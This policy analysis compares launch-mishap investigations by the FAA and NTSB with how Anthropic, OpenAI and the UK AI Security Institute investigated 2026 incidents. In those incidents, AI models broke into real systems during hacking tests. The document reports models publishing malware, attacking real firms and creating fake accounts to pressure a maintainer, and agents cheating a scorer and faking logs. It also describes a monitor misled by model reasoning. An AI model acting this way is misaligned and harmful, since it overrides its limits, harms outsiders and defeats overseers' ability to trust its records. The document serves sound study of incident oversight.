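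FAA officials gave two main reasons for relying on companies to investigate their own failures. Each company's rockets are highly specialised, and the people who built them know them best. The agency also lacked the staff. Officials said that acquiring the necessary expertise would be an immense undertaking and that investigations would take 10 to 20 times longer. The agency had already cut inspection teams for some lower-risk launches from seven people to three.

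GAO reports no calculation behind the estimate that an investigation would take 10 to 20 times as long. New Glenn's April 2026 mishap went from declaration to accepted findings in 33 days. At 10 to 20 times that length, the process would take 11 to 22 months, a delay few launch companies could easily withstand.

NASA's experience suggests that an outside team can work much faster if it already knows the rocket. In August 2015, NASA assigned its own reviewers to the Falcon 9 failure. By the following January, SpaceX and NASA had dealt with every credible cause the reviewers had identified, in time for the next flight of that version. NASA had recently studied the Falcon 9 in depth to certify it for important science missions, and its reviewers also had SpaceX's fault tree and test results. The comparison is only rough, because they were checking SpaceX's investigation rather than conducting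 their own from scratch.

Still, it suggests that an AI regulator that wants a real choice about who investigates an incident would need to learn about developers' systems beforehand. Otherwise, like the FAA, it could have the legal power to take over an investigation but nobody able to conduct it.

### What outside reviewers found

GAO read 40 investigation reports and found that some identified what had broken but not why. One company attributed its mishap to a structural failure and did not ask how or why the structure had failed. GAO does not say how many of the 40 reports had this weakness, but FAA officials acknowledged that "a number of" them did.

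These reports predated the rule requiring companies to investigate root causes, which the FAA adopted in its 2021 overhaul. The FAA had long considered such investigations good practice and later wrote them into its internal procedures, but those procedures bound only its own staff. Officials conceded that they should have done more to check for root causes when reviewing companies' reports. Since GAO did not assess any reports written under the new rule, its audit cannot show whether the rule has worked.

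In 2020, the FAA began paying for second opinions on mishap investigations from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that specialises in space. By August 2023, the centre had reviewed four investigations and was working on several more. The FAA liked the results enough to start requesting the centre's help with most mishaps.

The reviews identified systemic problems that the companies had not reported. In one case, the company named two likely direct causes, while the Aerospace Corporation found faults in several of the company's basic development processes. FAA officials agreed that the reviews explained the mishaps more broadly than the companies had. They said this did not necessarily mean the companies' investigations were too narrow, because the FAA had asked the reviewers to add wider observations.

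The point about the comparison is fair, since people who are asked a broader question usually give a broader answer. But it does not excuse the companies, because the FAA's own guidance describes root causes as mainly organisational. A root cause analysis should therefore uncover faults in a company's development processes.

NASA has independently reviewed two failures of FAA-licensed launches. GAO does not name them, but its descriptions match the 2015 Falcon 9 failure and the loss of an Antares rocket in October 2014. NASA agreed with the companies about the immediate cause of both.

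The Antares, built by Orbital ATK, lost thrust about 15 seconds after lift-off and fell back beside its launch pad. A pump in one engine had caught fire and exploded. According to GAO, the company's investigation gave an engine problem as the highly probable technical root cause. NASA's *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report* (2015) could not settle on a single cause and instead offered three, any of which might have been enough alone or in combination:

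- The pump's design was not robust enough for the way Antares used the engine.
- Foreign material had got into the pump.
- Someone had introduced a defect when making the pump.

NASA also examined why such an engine had been used. It was a modified version of one that Soviet engineers had designed for their Moon programme and built in the early 1970s. Neither Orbital ATK nor its engine supplier knew enough about the design or its history of failures, and they had not tested it thoroughly for its new use. NASA's team also criticised the agency's own launch risk assessments, which it thought could create a false sense of security.

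NASA and SpaceX disagreed about why the Falcon 9's strut had broken. SpaceX thought a material defect was the most probable reason. NASA agreed that this was possible, but considered damage during manufacture, incorrect installation and other explanations equally credible. It called the underlying problem a "design error". SpaceX had used an industrial-grade cast part where a failure could destroy the rocket, without adequate testing and without the fourfold safety margin that its manufacturer recommended.

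SpaceX blamed the part, while NASA blamed SpaceX's decision to use it. A company that blames defective metal may inspect its stock or change supplier, but one that accepts it chose badly has to examine how it selects and tests every other commercial part, as NASA recommended. NASA found another example of poor selection on the same rocket. SpaceX had used ordinary wire ropes despite the manufacturer's warning that some uses called for pre-stretched ones, though the ropes had not caused the accident.

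FAA officials told GAO that NASA gave them only the public summaries of such reviews, which were less useful without the underlying data and tests. The FAA, which had authority over the next launch, therefore saw less of the independent evidence than NASA, the launch customer.

These reviews cover only a handful of mishaps, which are not a random sample. NASA reviewed failures on its own missions, while the FAA considered a mishap's complexity and consequences when deciding whether to call in the Aerospace Corporation. The reviews therefore cannot show how often companies miss a root cause. But in these cases, the outside reviewers consistently found more wrong with how the company worked than the company itself did.

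### Can a company investigate itself?

Launch companies told GAO about several ways they keep investigations independent. One company keeps staff who worked on the failed rocket out of the investigation. Another usually takes the lead investigator from a safety department separate from the rest of the business. A third appoints a senior manager with technical experience and the authority to investigate any possible cause. Most of the companies and other stakeholders GAO interviewed supported the operator-led system.

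Companies also have commercial reasons to investigate properly. If a rocket keeps failing, customers will take their satellites elsewhere and investors may lose confidence. Insurers add some pressure, because the FAA requires launch companies to show they can pay for damage to others, and most do so by buying insurance. A space insurance executive told GAO that insurers look closely at new rockets, including the safety zones and the system for ending a dangerous flight.

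Those reasons apply most strongly to finding the technical cause. A company that wants its next launch to succeed needs to know which strut broke. It has less to gain from telling its regulator that managers approved an untested part, especially if the admission could delay flights or worry customers. As the executive described them, the insurer's checks also deal more with the harm a failed rocket could do to others than with why it might fail.

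Officials at the National Transportation Safety Board told GAO that a launch company investigating its own activities inherently has an interest in the findings. Separate teams reduce this problem but can't remove it, because everyone involved still works for a company that loses money while its rocket is grounded. An insurer was also concerned that newer companies might lack the experience to investigate rigorously. Closer FAA supervision could make up for that inexperience, but making the investigators more independent would not.

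Some stakeholders also doubted that companies would report their own breaches of the rules, as the FAA expects them to during an investigation. The FAA had found breaches related to about 11 per cent of mishaps. Its officials believed that no company had ever failed to report one, and said they had never seen a company deliberately hide one. But the FAA depends heavily on the companies for its information, so its officials would not know about a breach that a company had successfully hidden.

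An AI developer is likely to face less pressure from its customers than a launch company does. When a rocket fails, the customer often loses a satellite and wants to know why before booking another launch. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's products still worked and its customers lost nothing. Hugging Face could demand an explanation, but it could not withhold future business as a satellite owner can.

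NASA's role in the Falcon 9 case shows how much a customer with expertise and contractual rights can achieve. NASA had booked a later launch on the same version of the rocket, and its contract allowed it to reject any finding, root cause or corrective action from SpaceX's investigators. A government that buys AI services could seek similar terms, but they would cover only developers that wanted its business.

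### GAO's two recommendations

GAO made two recommendations, and the FAA agreed with both. The first was to set criteria for deciding when a company may lead an investigation. FAA procedures referred only to the "nature and consequences" of a mishap, without defining either. FAA officials said they had left the terms vague to keep their flexibility, and field staff said they relied on judgement and experience. GAO replied that without a clear standard the FAA could not be sure its decisions were consistent.

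This recommendation was still open at GAO's last published update. In September 2025, the FAA sent documents showing that its regulations authorise licensed companies to lead investigations of incidents within the scope of their licences. GAO did not accept this response because the documents gave no criteria for deciding an individual case. FAA officials had also told the auditors earlier that they decided case by case, whereas the 2025 documents describe a standing permission.

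GAO's second recommendation was that the FAA evaluate whether the investigation process works, which the FAA admitted it had never done. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented in September 2025, after the FAA supplied a written evaluation. The FAA had reviewed its procedures, consulted people inside and outside the agency and drawn on past investigations. It then updated its procedures for returning rockets to flight, introduced software to track each mishap from beginning to end and made it easier for outsiders to obtain its documents on investigations.

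Those changes should make the process easier to manage and follow. GAO's summary of the evaluation mentions no comparison of the causes companies reported with those outside reviewers found, and no count of failures that recurred after a company had reported fixing them.

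## How AI developers investigated the security incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Like a launch company after a mishap, it investigated the failures itself. It published an early explanation, revised it within six weeks and described the experiments behind the change, so outsiders can see how its view of the cause developed. OpenAI and a British government institute also published investigations of similar incidents that summer.

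### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the data. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its released models for hacking, as developers normally do to measure what a model can do.

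Each incident involved a different model, as Anthropic set out in its September assessment:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all run by security companies that scan new software. The model used credentials from one of them to enter that company's database.
- Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and attacked it. It did this in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
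- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to the target. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It got into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

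The Falcon 9 failure was over in less than a second, but each of these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching could have intervened. Anthropic acknowledged in July that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

### The search that missed one

Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its three posts give this sequence:

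- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its incident.
- 23 July: Anthropic began searching its test transcripts. It found signs of internet access and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day.
- 24 July: It identified three incidents, the earliest dating from April.
- 27 July: It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations, though it had still not managed to reach one of them three days later.
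- 30 July: It published its first account.
- August: It discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January.
- 31 August: It published an interim account of the causes and announced that its hacking evaluations had resumed.
- 9 September: It published its full assessment.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Without the company's search, they might never have learned of them.

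That first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. But the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to discuss an outside review. Anthropic staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, before it had reported anything.

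Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as records from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

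Finding all four again is a useful but small check on the method. Using Claude as the reviewer also carries a risk, because a reviewer can be misled by the reasoning in a transcript. Anthropic discovered this when it tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

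### From a faulty test to the models' conduct

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told they had no internet access and so had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three, a research model, had stopped without prompting.

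The July post already contained evidence for a harsher reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, but still mainly blamed the faulty setup.

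Anthropic's interim account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, which the company later called biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The second was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment kept both explanations and supported them with experiments.

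| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| **Explanation** | Mainly the test setup and operations | A setup error, which exposed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| **Mythos 5's view that it was in a simulation** | A mistaken belief | Poorly justified, and perhaps not entirely genuine |
| **The research model's decision to stop** | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck |
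| **Case of most concern** | Opus 4.7, because of the data it reached | Mythos 5, because of how it behaved |

Anthropic still called the setup error the proximate cause and believed that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But it withdrew its earlier confidence about what the models had believed. It had based that confidence on what the models wrote about themselves, and it blamed this mistake on the rush to disclose.

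Blaming a misconfigured test was more comfortable for Anthropic, much as blaming a defective part is for a launch company, because it could correct the configuration without casting doubt on models it was offering to customers. Anthropic nevertheless revised its finding to a less comfortable one and published it, which gives some support to letting developers investigate themselves. That evidence is limited because it comes from one revision by one company, and Anthropic knew by then that METR was going to examine the same transcripts.

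### Re-running an incident

Much of the evidence for the September account came from a method called resampling. Researchers take the stored transcript of an incident and cut it off at a chosen moment, such as just before a harmful action. They change one thing, perhaps by adding a clue that the target is real, and let the model continue. They repeat this many times with and without the change, and compare how often the model takes the harmful action. If adding the clue makes the rate fall sharply, its absence helped cause the behaviour.

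The published rates, from Anthropic, point to a different explanation for each model:

| Point in the incident | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan** | Nothing | Acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time |
| | Added evidence that the systems were real | Still about 45% |
| | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
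| **Research model, where it had originally stopped** | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs |
| | Made the company look fictitious | Never stopped |
| | Inserted into its reasoning that the company was real | Always stopped |
| **Opus 4.7, attacking the real company** | Nothing | Continued to access the site in about 69% of runs |
| | Added a record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
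| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Added a forceful instruction from the operator | Never continued |

When Mythos 5 had better evidence, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the rate of harmful action hardly changed. If it had made an honest mistake, the better evidence should have made it more cautious.

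A second experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Researchers showed each result the model had seen during the incident separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1 per cent. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it stopped doing so after it had settled on a plan.

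Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so a sign denying permission deterred it, while proof that the company was real did not. The research model's restraint, which had looked encouraging in July, recurred in only about one in 18 re-runs. But when the instructions gave it a proper way to abandon a broken task, it always did so within four steps of finding that its target was gone. This suggests that developers could easily change their tests to include such an option.

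Rocket investigators cannot measure rates like these after the rocket is destroyed, so they may not know whether the failure had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. A developer that has kept the model and the transcript can also test each explanation separately, whereas NASA could not determine which of three possible causes was responsible for the Antares failure.

The method has weaknesses. A re-run starts partway through, so the model can still see its earlier misconduct, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic found signs of this effect in Mythos 5. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when placed three steps earlier. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model simulates the replies of outside systems. AI graders classify the results, so Anthropic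 trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

The company also built simulated exercises so that models could start from the beginning instead of midway. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of those runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures do not show how often the original incident would recur, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour. They are also limited because any model that concluded an exercise was fake was correct.

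### Why the models behaved this way

Re-running an incident can show what influenced a model at the time but not how it acquired the tendency, so Anthropic also examined the model's training. The company could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. Milder versions appeared in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes across five recent models. They did not become more common as training went on, so the training did not seem to be rewarding them directly.

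The inquiry did find one decision by Anthropic that probably made matters worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that taught it to respect limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, whose training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees had found that version much more usable, and it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within the usual variation.

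To test the effect of that choice, the company later resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, this time with a wider range of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the saved copy averaged about 5.2, the retrained version about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out, and says it will not accept such a compromise in more powerful models.

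This finding is closer to what the FAA means by a root cause than anything in the July post. It concerns how the company weighed convenience against a weak warning, and the company can change how it makes such decisions. It also resembles NASA's criticism of SpaceX for choosing an unsuitable part, except that here the company criticised itself.

Anthropic explained the containment failure less fully. In August, it reported that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. None of the three posts explains how the misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access arose, or why neither company checked the connection before the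 tests began. An FAA official who asked "why?" five times would have raised both questions fairly soon. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, which may answer them.

### METR's investigation

METR had argued in July that developers should systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

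By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. METR would get transcripts from before and after the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

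Without an extension, the eight weeks would have ended by early November, but no findings appear to be public. METR's publication list has entries up to 5 November 2026, none of them on these incidents. The list is incomplete, since it omits a report that METR staff published in August on the OpenAI incident. For now, every published rate and explanation for the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others, saying in July that it had to protect the affected organisations.

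### OpenAI's incident

OpenAI investigated a much larger event, the Hugging Face break-in. The activity that led to it began in May, and the attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which draws lessons for both security and alignment. The company also identified other outside parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used.

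On the same day, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that would score their test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require, and agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat.

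The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. They received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they had agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, mostly about which models were involved, what they did and how they reasoned. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. One commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the LessWrong forum welcomed the inquiry but objected that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow.

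Wijk and colleagues also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same under different conditions, which was the method that had changed Anthropic's account.

Even the logs were not fully reliable, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, which agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. Launch investigators often have to work with missing data, but they don't have to consider deliberate falsification by the system they are investigating.

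The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, even though that model accounted for the other 5 per cent of the attacking agents. They warned that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them deliberately. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it.

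OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### A government institute investigates itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

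AISI (2026) described the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no resulting harm and scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, The Record reported. Anthropic's July explanation had relied mostly on an accidentally open internet connection. That could not explain this case, because AISI had connected the models to the internet deliberately, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

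The institute and Anthropic investigated the incident separately and both published their results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often dismissed its targets as simulated on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. These findings are the best outside support for Anthropic's September account, because a different team reached much the same diagnosis from a different incident.

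Here, though, the government body was the operator. AISI designed and ran the exercise, held the records, and led the inquiry into what went wrong. Involving a public institution in testing does not by itself separate the investigator from the organisation that had the accident.

### Meta, Google and a false police tip

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta's case came out through the press. In a list of recent incidents, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a Reuters story of 5 August, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A launch company can't leave it to journalists to inform its regulator, because it has at most 24 hours to notify the FAA of a mishap.

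In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

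These cases are consistent with the search of 481 million transcripts, which had ruled out only other incidents as severe as the four break-ins. But they show that less severe incidents can also do harm. A false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, even if no one breaks into a computer.

### The launch steps, present and missing

Set against the five steps that follow a launch mishap, Anthropic's handling of its four break-ins looks like this:

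| Launch step | What Anthropic did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Report** | Notified Irregular and the first three organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and told the public after six | Any mention of a report to a regulator |
| **Investigate** | Searched its transcripts, analysed the models and brought in METR | A plan approved in advance, and official oversight |
| **Find the cause** | Identified the setup error and two failings in the models, and tested competing explanations | An explanation of why nobody checked the connection |
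| **Correct** | Added monitors that block escape attempts, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | A regulator to check the changes |
| **Obtain permission** | Stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and had resumed them by 31 August | Anyone outside the company whose permission it needed |

Anthropic restarted its tests at least nine days before it published its full assessment, having decided for itself that its new protections were good enough. Launch companies sometimes fly again during an investigation too, but only with the FAA's permission. Anthropic also decided for itself when to resume higher-risk training tasks, which it had paused for several weeks. It still had some of them on hold at the end of August.

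A regulator could also have challenged the July explanation, as FAA staff can when they review a draft report. An official reading Anthropic's first post might have asked why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, or why the research model's single decision to stop should reassure anyone. Anthropic later examined both points, though nobody could have required it to.

The explanation also affects which activities have to stop. Pausing the tests was enough if the test setup was the whole problem, but if the models' conduct contributed, a regulator would also have to consider whether to restrict the models. Anthropic paused evaluations and some training. It did not mention withdrawing the models in its posts, and selected partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. Anthropic argues that the models can stay in use because this behaviour is unlikely unless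 someone has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right, but under the FAA's launch rules the operator would have to convince the agency of it.

The same gap appeared before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested the model in simulated hacking exercises, with its safeguards against misuse turned off. It attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. AISI is a research organisation, so it could publish that result but could not make OpenAI delay the release.

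## When an outside body investigates instead

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, led the investigation of only one of the 50 launch mishaps that GAO counted. In that case, the fatal SpaceShipTwo crash, the NTSB made findings about the regulator as well as the company. AI has no comparable body. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead signed agreements that let outside evaluators work inside the company, on terms that no law requires.

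### How the NTSB works

The NTSB determines an accident's probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another. It does not license launches or punish companies, and it cannot write regulations (Claims Journal, 2022). Its inquiries have no opposing sides and do not assign blame, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. The FAA can decline the NTSB's recommendations, and the agencies often clash when the NTSB thinks the FAA is ignoring them.

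According to the guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the board regards recommendations as its most important product. They can address faults that did not cause the accident, and the board can issue urgent ones before an investigation ends.

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, about 2,000 of them in aviation. It manages this partly by enlisting the companies involved as parties to the investigation, as NTSB's *The Party System* describes. By law, the FAA is a party to every aviation accident investigation. The board chooses the other parties, such as the manufacturer, and accepts only organisations whose technical knowledge it needs. It excludes lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or claimants.

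An NTSB investigator leads each group of specialists, and each group examines one aspect of the accident. The members sign a shared set of notes, and anyone who disagrees writes the objection into them. Company staff may not withhold relevant information from the board. They need its permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation, and their company may not comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts its final report. The board can expel a company from the investigation for breaking these rules.

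The companies take part only in gathering the facts. NTSB staff analyse the evidence and write the report without them, and the board's five members vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). A company may submit its own proposed findings, which the board places in a public file with the factual reports so that outsiders can compare the company's explanation with the official one.

A company can still influence the result, since its engineers know best which records exist and which tests might be revealing. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review more than 20 years old, found that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but warned that conflicts of interest could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity.

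### The 2022 agreement on launch failures

Both the NTSB and the FAA have authority to investigate commercial launch failures. In November 2021, the NTSB proposed a rule to set out its role. SpaceNews reported that launch companies objected that the rule duplicated FAA requirements, and that the FAA wanted to update an existing agreement between the agencies instead.

The agencies settled the dispute in September 2022 with NTSB and FAA's *Memorandum of Agreement Concerning Commercial Space Mishap Investigations* (2022). The NTSB leads in two circumstances:

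- The mishap kills or seriously injures anyone, whether on board or not.
- Debris damages property unconnected with the launch in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury.

Property here means buildings and other structures, anything that transports people or goods, and places that people occupy or are meant to occupy. The FAA leads in every other case, and in practice the operator has investigated.

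The FAA is a party to investigations led by the NTSB, and the NTSB observes those led by the FAA. They share evidence but reach separate conclusions. Whichever agency leads, the FAA decides whether the company can keep operating under its licence.

The agencies aim to finish a factual report within ten months, though a complex failure may take longer. The lead agency should announce in less than four weeks which areas it has ruled out. Either agency can withdraw from the agreement, but the NTSB would keep the investigative powers that Congress gave it.

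### SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a spaceplane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic. On 31 October 2014 it broke up over California about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot was seriously injured. Nobody on the ground was hurt, though a couple of pieces landed about 50 kilometres away, near a high school and on a golf course.

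The spaceplane had a "feather", a pair of tail booms that rotated upwards to slow and steady it on the way down. Locks held the booms down while the craft accelerated past the speed of sound, because the airflow could force them up. Alsbury was supposed to release the locks at 1.4 times the speed of sound but did so just after 0.8. The booms rose and the craft tore apart, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*.

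Unlocking the feather too late was also risky. If the locks jammed, the crew had to find out while they could still abandon the climb and land safely, so they were to shut down the motor if the feather was still locked at 1.8 times the speed of sound. Alsbury had memorised his tasks and had not experienced the vibration and forces of powered flight for 18 months. NTSB investigators thought these pressures had probably contributed to his mistake, but could not establish exactly why he made it.

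They were much surer about the company. Scaled's engineers knew that opening the feather at that speed would destroy the craft, but had never considered that a pilot might unlock it early. The Space Review's *A failure of foresight and oversight* recounts that Scaled and Virgin Galactic held a four-hour meeting shortly before the flight to ask what else they might have missed. They discussed the feather locks "quite a bit", but not the danger of releasing them too soon.

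NTSB staff drafted a probable cause that put Alsbury's action first and listed Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error as a contributing factor. The chairman, Christopher Hart, wanted more emphasis on Scaled's failure. After a half-hour recess, the board unanimously reversed the order. The probable cause became Scaled's failure, which had "set the stage" for what Alsbury did. Another board member, Robert Sumwalt, said at the hearing that "a mistake is oftentimes a symptom of a flawed system."

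The board also examined how the FAA had come to allow the flight. Scaled was flying under an experimental permit, and its hazard analysis did not cover human or software error, which the rules required. In 2013 the FAA waived the requirement, although Scaled had not specifically asked it to. An FAA employee told investigators that managers often deleted questions staff wanted to ask the company, saying they did not concern public safety. An FAA consultant had told staff that Scaled's approach did not account for every possible failure. Staff also described pressure to issue permits, which Hart took to mean tight deadlines and disputes over the line between public safety and mission success.

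The NTSB made ten recommendations, eight of them to the FAA. In one, it asked the FAA to make sure that applicants identify every task that could cause a catastrophe if one crew member performed it wrongly or at the wrong time.

An investigation led by Scaled might well have found the company's own omission, since its engineers spoke openly about it to the NTSB. It would have been much less likely to explain the FAA's part. A company investigator could not have made FAA employees account for the deleted questions and would have had to criticise the agency that issued the company's permits. The FAA would then have reviewed a report on its own waiver.

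Like SpaceShipTwo, Anthropic's hacking tests relied largely on one layer of protection, and a single configuration error exposed real companies. The UK AI Security Institute was in a position like the FAA's when agents attacked outsiders during one of its tests, because it had to investigate its own choices. A regulator that approved a developer's test plans would be in the same position if an approved test went wrong.

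### Proposals for AI investigators

Proposals for outside AI investigations differ in how much power they would give the investigator. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes the most power, which would let the investigating agency order changes across the industry. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a document about the threat the system might pose to the country.

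The agency would investigate incidents, as the NTSB does, and regulate developers, as the FAA does. Developers could not ignore its findings the way the FAA can ignore the NTSB's. But if the agency had already examined a developer's safeguards, it would also be judging its own work, so a separate board would have to check it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed a hybrid system of compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports, and an investigative board. The mix of reports would help because developers and victims each see only part of an incident. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. An outsider may also sometimes spot what a developer's monitoring has missed.

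The Aspen Policy Academy has drawn up a plan for Utah. A state can act without waiting for Congress, but its investigators would need to get logs from developers based elsewhere, mostly in California.

At first, any of these bodies would need the power to demand evidence more than the power to order changes. The three outsiders who examined the Hugging Face break-in worked from only seven agreed questions and could not run the main model involved. A government board that depended on the developer's permission could face the same limits.

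### Would a severity threshold work for AI?

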